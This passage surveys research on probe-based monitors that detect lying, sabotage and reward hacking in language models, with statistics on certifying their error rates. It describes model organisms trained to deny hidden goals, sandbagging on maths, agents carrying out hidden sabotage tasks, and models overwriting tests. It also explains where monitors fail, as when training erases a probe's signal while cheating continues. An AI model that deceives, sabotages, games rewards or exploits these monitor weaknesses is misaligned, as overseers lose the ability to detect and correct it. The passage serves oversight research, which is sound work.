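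Existing model organisms may not meet this requirement. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Researchers built many of these organisms on Llama-3.3-70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Without any special training, it falsely reported having hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20 percent of questions, compared with 0 to 2.5 percent for two newer Qwen models.

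The team therefore built 13 new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. The organisms cover seven hidden behaviours, one of which did not work reliably on the older model. One organism assumes that the user is a woman but denies having any information about the user's gender. To train each organism, the researchers first described the behaviour in a prompt and collected the model's answers, including its reasoning. Another model edited these for consistency, and the researchers then trained the organism on them without the prompt. The finished organism states its belief in its reasoning but denies it in its answer.

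They kept only lies in which the reasoning showed the belief. Because they had trained the organisms to write such reasoning, they also tested whether the organisms acted on the belief in tasks outside the training data. For example, in a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the verb ending depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. The organisms based on the older Qwen model behaved as if they held the belief about gender in 60 percent of such tasks, and those based on the newer one in 78 percent, compared with 49 percent for the best earlier organism of this type. The organisms that deliberately did badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of unfamiliar maths questions.

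The researchers compared four detectors. One was a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the answer and the reasoning. The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method. The Did-You-Lie probe, a new design, reads the activation as the tested model answers the question "Did you lie in the last message?" The fourth detector classifies the pattern of probabilities that the tested model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions posed after the suspect answer.

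They first tested the detectors on prompted lies by instructing models to answer trivia questions either honestly or dishonestly. The test used about 5,000 answers per model and only included questions that the model answered correctly when nobody asked it to lie. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

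The probes and the unrelated questions did much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that are not flagged, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
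| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still tended to score trained lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chat did not separate the two well. For example, if the probe had caught 5 percent of the lies and flagged 1 percent of the honest answers, its balanced accuracy would have been 0.52.

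Training may not be the only cause of the drop. When the researchers prompted a model to show the gender behaviour instead of training it to, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5. Both apparently fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training seems to have made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

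The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates the method's value, because the researchers had kept only lies visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can test detectors only on lies that at least one method already catches, because proving that a model is lying requires some other method that reveals its belief. They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope remains plausible.

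### Catching sabotage

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results. The team built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), and trained larger probes on it. Most of the training lies are recognisable from the transcript alone, as when an assistant misreports what a software tool returned. This avoids the problem of belief in training, because a competent model can be expected to believe what the transcript shows. About three quarters of the transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, followed by a true or false reply. The researchers used Claude Fable 5 to check the labels and estimated that 0.74 percent were wrong.

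They then tested the probes on sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent uses software tools. The agent has an ordinary task, and in some runs it also has instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each action, the researchers add the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer themselves, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The monitor's score is the difference:

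score = probe(No) − probe(Yes)

If something about the conversation raises both probe scores by the same amount, the subtraction cancels it.

With the largest Qwen3.5 model as the agent, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, where one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. Performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

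A company can't expect quite the same results in live use, because the researchers set each threshold on the test data and every saboteur was following instructions. The choice of question also matters in long runs. In BashArena, the general question caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. That question suits a monitor for hidden tasks, but it might miss an agent that causes harm in some other way.

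### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether probes could detect lies that can't be identified from the transcript. Two model organisms each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. The researchers removed the reasoning, so the transcripts were structurally identical. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

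This was the best case among eight organisms. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, and Hollinsworth's team built the eighth, which steers some customers towards an invented cloud company called Bird Labs. In each test, the lies are an organism's denials of its own goal, and the honest answers are its denials of goals it doesn't have. The comparison also includes the organism's self-report, the probability it assigns to admitting the lie rather than denying it when asked "Did you respond truthfully?"

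| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms | Lies self-report caught at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
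| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe and the self-report are about equally good overall, with median AUROCs of 0.908 and 0.913. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the self-report is itself close to a linear probe. If x is the activation from which the model computes its next-token probabilities, and u_No and u_Yes are the weights it uses for the two answers, then

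log p(No) − log p(Yes) = (u_No − u_Yes)·x

The simple formula's weights come from the language model's own training, not from labelled lies. On these model organisms, a probe with millions of parameters, trained on a large collection of lies, did no better on average than the formula. The probe might do better on a model that had learned to give confident denials, since that would directly affect the self-report.

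An organism's goal is also the subject that its training changed, so its activations might be unusual whenever that subject comes up, whether or not it is lying. Training may have made the signal prominent in the sleeper agents in the same way. The Bird Labs organism provides a partial check, because it recommends the company only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. It did so for 158 of 159 questions about renting processors with enterprise customers and for none of 159 with free users. It denied the goal to both groups. At the threshold that caught 94 percent of the lies to enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free users. Since the weights and the subject were the same for both groups, the subject alone can't explain why the probe flagged the lies.

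Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which might be said to believe that it has no such goal. If so, the probe correctly raised no alarm. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing, even though the same model was misleading enterprise customers.

The probe caught only 5 percent of the maths organism's denials that it had its goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when it denied it. A different, more resource-intensive method of reading its activations also did worse on this organism than on the others. When the researchers put an example of the model's own deliberate mistakes earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

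This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because if researchers treat a missed lie as a sign that the model had no belief to hide, no result could count against the probe. On 94 percent of Cooney and colleagues' unfamiliar maths questions, the same model organisms reasoned about underperforming, and the test included only denials in which the model's reasoning had shown the goal before it was removed. The example may have restored the model's belief, or only given the probe evidence that the denial was false.

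Two other tests don't use specially trained model organisms. In one, the researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then used a hint to push it to another answer. Their most complex probe detected the changed answers almost perfectly in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, but so did the self-report. In the other test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A Claude model labelled these answers by reading them, so a text monitor that isn't censored in the same way can also recognise the falsehoods.

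### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same seven organisms, partly because they measured success differently. Cooney and colleagues emphasise balanced accuracy at a threshold set on other data, while Hollinsworth and colleagues emphasise AUROC. At a false alarm rate of 2 percent, the newer probe caught a median of 37 percent of the lies from these organisms. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, only slightly above the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65. The newer probe also had the advantage of a threshold set on each organism's own honest answers.

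The newer probe does rank the answers better. In a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in the transcript and asked no follow-up question. They also included simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each reading one layer. The ranges in the table cover four layers.

| AUROC | Did-You-Lie probe | Linear probe trained on FIBS | Large probe trained on FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
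| Four organisms with various behaviours | 0.74 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.91 |
| Two gender organisms | 0.83 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Maths organism | 0.74 | 0.60–0.79 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.94 |

The median gap is 0.19. The larger probe design, which combines several layers and many tokens, accounts for about 0.09 of the gap when compared with the best single layer, and for all of it when compared with the worst. Any remainder may come from the training data, since Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on lies about which country a city is in. But the studies also differ in their questions, their honest examples and the point at which they read the activations, and nobody has tested these differences separately. The earlier figures are averages over model organisms built on two Qwen models, whereas the later ones cover only the newer model.

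The reasoning may also have helped the large probe, because the hidden belief is written out in it. When the researchers removed the reasoning and asked a follow-up question, the AUROC on the gender organisms fell from 0.95 to between 0.81 and 0.83.

### One probe or several?

Probes can fail badly on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. EleutherAI trained more than ten linear probes for a lie-detection contest it entered in July 2026. It later tested five of them on a broad collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but ranked honest answers above lies on at least one. Reversing the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 would raise its AUROC to 0.7, but an operator with no labelled lies from the new setting can't tell that the scores need reversing. The organisers' baseline, a version of the Did-You-Lie probe, had a mean AUROC of 0.565.

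EleutherAI's best entry that used no data from inside the suspect model had an AUROC of 0.926. A small language model answered the question itself, listed the factual claims in the suspect model's reply and judged whether they were honest. Adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the AUROC to 0.945, but that entry still relied mostly on the text method. It used a linear probe only when the transcript involved software tools and contained no checkable claims.

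One response is to build a separate probe for each kind of deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt used in training explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance. Prompts written for particular types of deception raised the AUROC by an average of 0.108 across ten datasets. This was a reported relative gain of 20.5 percent, which implies a starting AUROC of only about 0.53. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on this more varied data, its median balanced accuracy across their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

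Hollinsworth and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained one large probe on 28 families of examples. Their results suggest that much of the earlier failure came from narrow training data and simple probes. The contest took place before they published FIBS, so it doesn't show whether their probe would also rank honest answers above lies in some settings.

### Cheating during training

Reward hacking is cheating on the measure that determines a model's reward. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. Reward hacking is often easier to label than lying, because researchers can check whether the tests changed without knowing what the model believed.

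Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, look for signs of such cheating while a model is still writing. They argue that it can be hard to recognise from the finished output alone. A monitor that works during writing could stop an agent before it acts, whereas checking the finished answer may be too late. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a September 2026 study by Bergen and colleagues, *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations*, as evidence that probes are promising for detecting reward hacking in coding tasks.

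A developer may also want to use the monitor to prevent the model from learning to cheat. *Steering RL Training* sets up an experiment in which a Qwen model learned to cheat within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run and ended up cheating 79 percent of the time in the evaluation. The study compares a probe, a language-model judge, a perfect monitor and a deliberately weakened version of it. Each monitor either penalizes the answers it flags or removes them from training.

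A monitor's misses matter more during training than in ordinary use. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers involve cheating and the monitor flags 54 of those. If the developer removes the flagged answers, 46 remain, including six that involve cheating and still receive their reward. Training then strengthens the kind of cheating that the monitor misses. Penalising flagged answers adds more pressure, because it also pushes the model away from the cheating that the monitor detects. If the monitor is a probe, training could also remove the signal that the probe detects while the model continues to cheat.

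### What can activations add to the text?

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states a limit that applies to every probe. Let O be the complete input that the model has received, and let Y be the property that the monitor should detect. In a fixed model, the activation A is completely determined by the input, so A = f(O) and

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is how much information the activation adds about Y for someone who already has the input. It is zero because any alarm rule h that uses the activation can be rewritten as h(f(O)), which uses only the input. The best possible rule based on the input is therefore at least as good as the best possible one based on the activation.

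Gao's result covers a fixed model, so the two identical denials don't contradict it. Suppose two models produce the same transcript, and an auditor receives it from one of them, with equal probability. The model with the hidden goal has an activation of 1, and the other has an activation of 0. With only the transcript, the auditor can do no better than guess whether the model has the goal. The activation reveals the answer, so it adds one bit of information. It would add nothing if the auditor already knew which model wrote the transcript and which one had the goal. The auditor lacked information about the model's weights, which the transcript didn't provide. Gao therefore requires anyone who compares a probe with a text monitor to say what information the text monitor lacked.

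A transcript can also contain more evidence than it seems to. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, in which Gemma 3 27B says that it doesn't know the answer. The reply was false for half of the questions, which the model had answered correctly every time in tests, and true for the rest, which it had answered incorrectly every time. Three language models that read only the text could partly tell the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. They seem to have relied on their own knowledge, since different models can often answer the same questions. This shouldn't work for detecting a hidden goal that researchers have trained into only one model.

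Gao's limit also assumes that whoever reads the input has unlimited computing power. A real text monitor may fail to compute something that the monitored model has already computed. In that case, a probe can be more accurate even though the activation contains no information beyond what is in the input.

The sabotage results don't show how much of the probes' advantage has this cause. The text monitors had access to neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, while the probes read activations that depend on the system prompt. The probes can't have succeeded just by detecting a hidden instruction, because the instruction was also present during the steps before the sabotage began, which counted as harmless. But the instruction could still have helped them recognise which later actions belonged to the hidden task. To measure what the activations add, researchers would have to repeat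 the comparison with text monitors that have the same system prompt.

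## What error rates can be guaranteed statistically?

To bound the error rate of a finished probe, a company needs a fair sample of labelled cases that were not used to train the probe. The size of the sample limits how strong the bound can be.

### How a clean test becomes a bound

Suppose a company runs its monitor on 59 harmless requests and gets no false alarms. If each harmless request independently sets off an alarm with probability α, the probability of no false alarms in m requests is (1 − α)^m. For α = 0.05 and m = 59, this is 0.0485. The monitor's true false alarm rate could still be above 5 percent, but a monitor with such a rate would produce no false alarms on 59 requests less than one time in 20.

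In general, the company chooses the rate α that it wants to certify and the risk δ of certifying a monitor that is worse. It needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the company needs 59 cases to certify a rate of at most 5 percent and 299 to certify a rate of at most 1 percent. For a small rate α, it needs about 3/α cases, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

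The company can also use the sample to set the threshold. Placing it at the highest of 59 harmless scores gives the same guarantee. The false alarm rate can exceed 5 percent only if all 59 cases missed the top 5 percent of harmless scores, which again happens less than one time in 20. Larger samples allow lower thresholds, which catch more violations. By Gao's calculations, 100 harmless cases guarantee a rate of at most 4.7 percent if the threshold is the second-highest score, and at most 8.9 percent if it is the fifth-highest. The method is older than language-model monitoring. Gao credits Tong, Feng and Li, whose *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses it to set thresholds for many standard classifiers.

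The cases have to be independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request give little more evidence than a single case, because a probe that gets one right will probably get the rest right.

### Bounding the misses

The same arithmetic applies to violations. If a monitor catches all of 299 independent violations, its miss rate is at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If it misses one, the same bound requires 473 violations. In Anthropic's test of Fable 5, the safeguards missed three of 410 exploit attempts. If those attempts were independent, the miss rate is at most about 1.9 percent with the same confidence, but only for attempts of that kind.

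Companies have millions of harmless requests but few real examples of the gravest violations. If a company has 20 confirmed cases and its probe catches all of them, the company can still guarantee only that the probe misses at most 14 percent of such violations. Testing more traffic may not help much. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour too rare to appear during development can become prominent once a model is in wide use. If a violation occurs in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of containing none. A service with ten million conversations a day will have about ten such violations daily.

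Developers can write or generate violations instead, but the bound then covers only violations like the ones they made. The error rate on other violations can be much higher, as with the lie detectors that worked on prompted lies but did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is another way to set a threshold with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a recipe that works with any model and any score. To limit false alarms, a company would

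1. fix everything about the probe, including its layer and pooling;
2. score n fresh harmless cases;
3. count, for each new request, the k calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one, and compute p = (k + 1)/(n + 1);
4. raise an alarm if p is no greater than the target false alarm rate.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 5 percent, the monitor raises an alarm when four or fewer calibration scores equal or exceed the new request's score. If the new request is harmless and comes from the same source as the calibration cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top five and causes a false alarm with probability 5/100. Ties can only lower this rate, because the formula ranks the new request below any calibration case with the same score.

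The number p is not the probability that the request is harmless. The 5 percent is also an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true false alarm rate exceeds 5 percent for about 44 percent of possible samples and is lower for the rest. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this guarantee with a stricter one, which limits the error rate for all but a fraction δ of samples. With 99 cases and δ = 0.05, the stricter guarantee requires a threshold at the second-highest harmless score instead of the fifth-highest, so the monitor catches fewer violations.

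Neither guarantee applies to an individual case. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit for the related task of keeping the opening steps of a model's written reasoning while limiting how often they contain an error. The limit applies across many pieces of reasoning, so the steps kept from any particular one may still contain a mistake.

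The recipe limits false alarms with any score, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch violations. If a probe's scores are random, the recipe still limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the monitor catches only 5 percent of violations.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured the downside the guarantee can have in practice. They used language models to classify emails as legitimate or unwanted (phishing or spam), aiming for a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The usual method is to choose a threshold that meets the target on a validation set. The table compares this method with conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails.

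| Classifier | False alarms, usual method | False alarms, conformal | Caught, usual method | Caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Conformal calibration met the target every time, but with GPT-4o it missed nearly half of the unwanted emails. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across the whole collection, so lowering the threshold by even one step would have caused too many false alarms. BERT gave 1,176 different scores and lost almost no detections. A probe's scores also vary almost continuously, so probes should have less of this problem.

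A company can instead calibrate on violations, which bounds the rate of misses but not the rate of false alarms. Bounding both requires a score that separates violations from non-violations well. Schirmer and colleagues compared two scores for catching wrong answers to maths problems. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions. The probabilities that the problem-solving model gave to its own words, which require no extra computation, caught about half.

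### Ten checks and one task

A monitor for an AI agent may score every action, and one alarm can be enough to stop the whole task. If a harmless task has ten checks, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401

If each check has a 5 percent false alarm rate and the checks are independent, a task with 20 checks has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Checks within one task are rarely independent, however. With ten checks, the same rate per check could produce false alarms in anywhere from 5 percent of tasks, if they all fall in the same tasks, to 50 percent, if no two do.

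The company can fix this by calibrating on whole tasks. It takes the highest score in each harmless task and treats it as a single case, so 59 tasks are enough to certify a rate of 5 percent per task, no matter how the checks depend on one another. This leaves less data, because 59 tasks with ten checks each count as 59 cases rather than 590. The bound also assumes that future tasks are about as long as the ones in the sample.

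### One violation in 100,000 requests

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a violation, and that a monitor detects 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests. Out of ten million requests, 100 are violations, and the monitor catches 95. It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

If π is the share of requests that are violations, the share of alarms that are real is

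precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detection rate must be at least (1 − π)/π times the false alarm rate, where π is the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict violence, gives the example of a 1 percent base rate, for which the ratio must be at least 99. At a base rate of one in 100,000, it must be at least 99,999. A monitor that detects 95 percent of violations could then raise at most one false alarm in about 105,000 harmless requests. By the sample-size formula, certifying that rate takes about 315,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. A random sample of that size would also contain about three real violations, which someone would have to find before counting the errors.

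Tests often hide this problem because they contain far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that use records of agents' actions to find compromised or misbehaving agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test cases. In the paper's own experiments, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2 percent of sessions were attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be real. Changing the proportion of difficult harmless sessions moved that figure between 3.9 and 11.7 percent. These detectors do not read activations, but the same arithmetic applies to probes.

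Low precision matters less when an alarm only triggers another check, as in Anthropic's two-stage system. Precision becomes critical at the last stage, where an alarm blocks a customer or takes up an investigator's time.

### Good rankings, poor alarms

In October 2026 Gao, who also derived the limit on what activations can add to the input, tested in four settings whether probes with a high AUROC make good alarms. In the first, probes look for high-stakes requests in McKenzie and colleagues' data. In the other three, they predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, whether an agent in AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, will carry out the hidden instructions, and whether a browser agent will fail at its task. Gao set thresholds for false alarm rates of 5 and 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, then applied them to new cases.

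| What the probe predicts | Calibration cases | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 69 | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.934 | 72% | 1.8% | 78% | 8.7% |
| Hijacked agent, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 53% | 18.7% |
| Hijacked agent, average of tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
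| Browser agent's failure | 23 | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |

The probe that averages over tokens has an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5 percent limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. By the formula above, the upper bound on its detection rate is about 7.6 percent. This comparison makes the probe look slightly worse than it should, because Gao ran the agent ten times on each case and calculated this AUROC over single attempts. He calculated both figures over whole cases for the last-token probe, which caught 2 of the 38.

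The browser row is empty because certifying even a 10 percent error rate takes 29 independent cases, and Gao had only 23. When there are too few cases, his procedure switches the alarm off, so reporting the lack of false alarms as a success would be misleading.

Small samples also explain part of the high-stakes result. With 69 calibration cases, the 5 percent threshold had to be set at the highest harmless score, and the actual false alarm rate was only 1 percent. More calibration data might have allowed a lower threshold and a higher detection rate. For refusals, the small sample mattered less. Even an uncertified threshold aimed at 5 percent caught only 75 percent of refusals, because too many refusals scored in the same range as the other requests.

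In Gao's tests, adding the probe to a simple text monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests caught at the 5 percent limit from 38 to 64 percent. For hijacked agents, however, adding the probe to a stronger text monitor did not improve detection.

A probe with a higher AUROC can catch less at a fixed false alarm limit. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to do well at low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 percent limit it caught 81 percent of refusals instead of 78 and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5 percent limit did much worse than the original, so the method is not yet reliable. Cheung and colleagues found similar reversals, where the score with the higher AUROC let them keep less of the reasoning at the same risk.

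### When new cases differ from the sample

In the AgentDojo test, Gao had certified a false alarm rate of at most 8.9 percent for the last-token probe, but the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 percent. If the new cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, a result that bad would have had a probability of about 0.2 percent. The new cases came from the same benchmark and agent but involved different user tasks, and that difference was apparently enough to push the false alarm rate above the bound.

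All of these bounds assume that deployment resembles calibration. The high-confidence ones require independent cases from a single population. Conformal calibration needs a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any result. If harmless traffic changes, Bista and colleagues give the weaker bound

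false alarm rate ≤ α + ε

where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new traffic, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. For example, suppose a company certifies a rate of 1 percent, and 3 percent of its harmless traffic then changes to a new kind of request that always triggers the alarm. The rate rises to about 4 percent. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, a 1 percent target produced 2.1 percent false alarms.

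However, nobody knows ε in advance. A company can watch for changes in its harmless traffic and recalibrate, but it usually has no new labelled violations to check for new misses, such as those of the Gemini probes on very long prompts.

An overall rate can also hide differences between types of traffic. Gao's text monitor for hijacked agents had an overall false alarm rate of 2.7 percent, but every false alarm came from tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3 percent. A company that wants to protect each group of customers needs a separate sample for each.

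The largest test of certified probes under changed conditions comes from robotics. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations of robot-control models to predict failures. They set thresholds to both limit false alarms and guarantee a minimum rate of early detection. Both targets held in every certified run on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false alarm target held in 40 to 86 percent of certified runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 21 percent for the other methods they tested. Better probes and calibration therefore helped, but the certificate was no longer dependable on unseen tasks.

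People can also deliberately optimise inputs, or a model's training, so that a probe misses violations. Error bounds calculated from ordinary samples do not cover such cases.

### After a model update

A probe is fitted to the activations of one version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. It then tested the unchanged probes after twelve kinds of model update.

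Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8 to 3.3 percent of comparisons, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent. The personal-data probes were affected most and the refusal probes least.

Detection at a low false alarm rate can fall more than these figures suggest. Across all the updates, the AUROC of the high-stakes probes fell by a median of 0.014, but their detection rate at 1 percent false alarms fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Duan reset the threshold after each update to keep false alarms at 1 percent, so a company that kept its old threshold could do worse.

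The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed, since probes retrained on them regained a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a formula that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. This repaired the original probe in all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a generous criterion, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70, but typical recoveries were nearly complete.

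A repaired probe needs a new certificate because its scores may have shifted relative to the threshold, even if it ranks cases as well as before. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the updated system and calibrating it on fresh harmless cases before using it.

### The same prompt, a different verdict

A probe's verdict on the same input can change even if the model hasn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding 0.004 and 0.004 first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions and therefore the activations.

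Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often this changes a probe's verdict by giving the same examples to three open models at different batch sizes and levels of numerical precision. The verdict changed 0.076 percent of the time for probes that read the end of the prompt and 2.8 percent of the time for probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer.

Most of the increase came from changes in the text. A tiny difference in the activations can change which word the model picks next, which then changes the rest of the answer. At the twentieth token, 12.9 percent of verdicts changed where the two answers had diverged, compared with 0.15 percent where they matched at every point Khatri checked.

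The effect on error rates was much smaller, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, so a statistical bound would be nearly unaffected. But an attack that the monitor caught in testing might pass when the same prompt arrives in a different batch. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam. He expects safety probes to be affected more, since they work at low false alarm rates on harder cases.

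### Training with the probe as a signal

When developers use a probe to discourage cheating during training, the error rate they measured beforehand is a poor guide to the probe's later error rate, because training changes the answers it classifies.

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested this on a small Qwen model in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). In one setting, the model could cheat on coding tasks by overwriting the tests. When the researchers penalised answers flagged by a probe or a language-model judge, most runs still ended in cheating. They also simulated monitors that gave the wrong verdict on a random 10 or 30 percent of answers. These worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of answer repeatedly, and a model can learn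 that pattern, which random errors don't have.

Discarding the flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the model's activations from shifting in ways that lowered the probe's scores, but the model still learned to cheat in some runs. In a medical setting, where the model could cheat by agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, combining this with easier problems and a lower alarm threshold reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without that loophole. The same approach achieved little in a third setting, where the model could earn a higher reward by inventing facts in biographies. The probe had caught 68 percent of the violations in the data used to build it, but only about 30 percent of the cheating that emerged during training.

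## Can it be proved that a probe will never miss?

A statistical bound doesn't cover inputs that someone has chosen in order to defeat the monitor. A proof about every allowed input would, because the attacker could choose only from inputs that the proof already covers. Let X be the set of allowed inputs, V a rule that gives 1 for violations and 0 for everything else, s the probe's score and t its threshold. The statement to prove is

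for every x in X: if V(x) = 1, then s(x) > t

Proving that a probe will never miss requires a rule written as a formula, an exact description of the network and its probe, and a check that finishes in a reasonable time.

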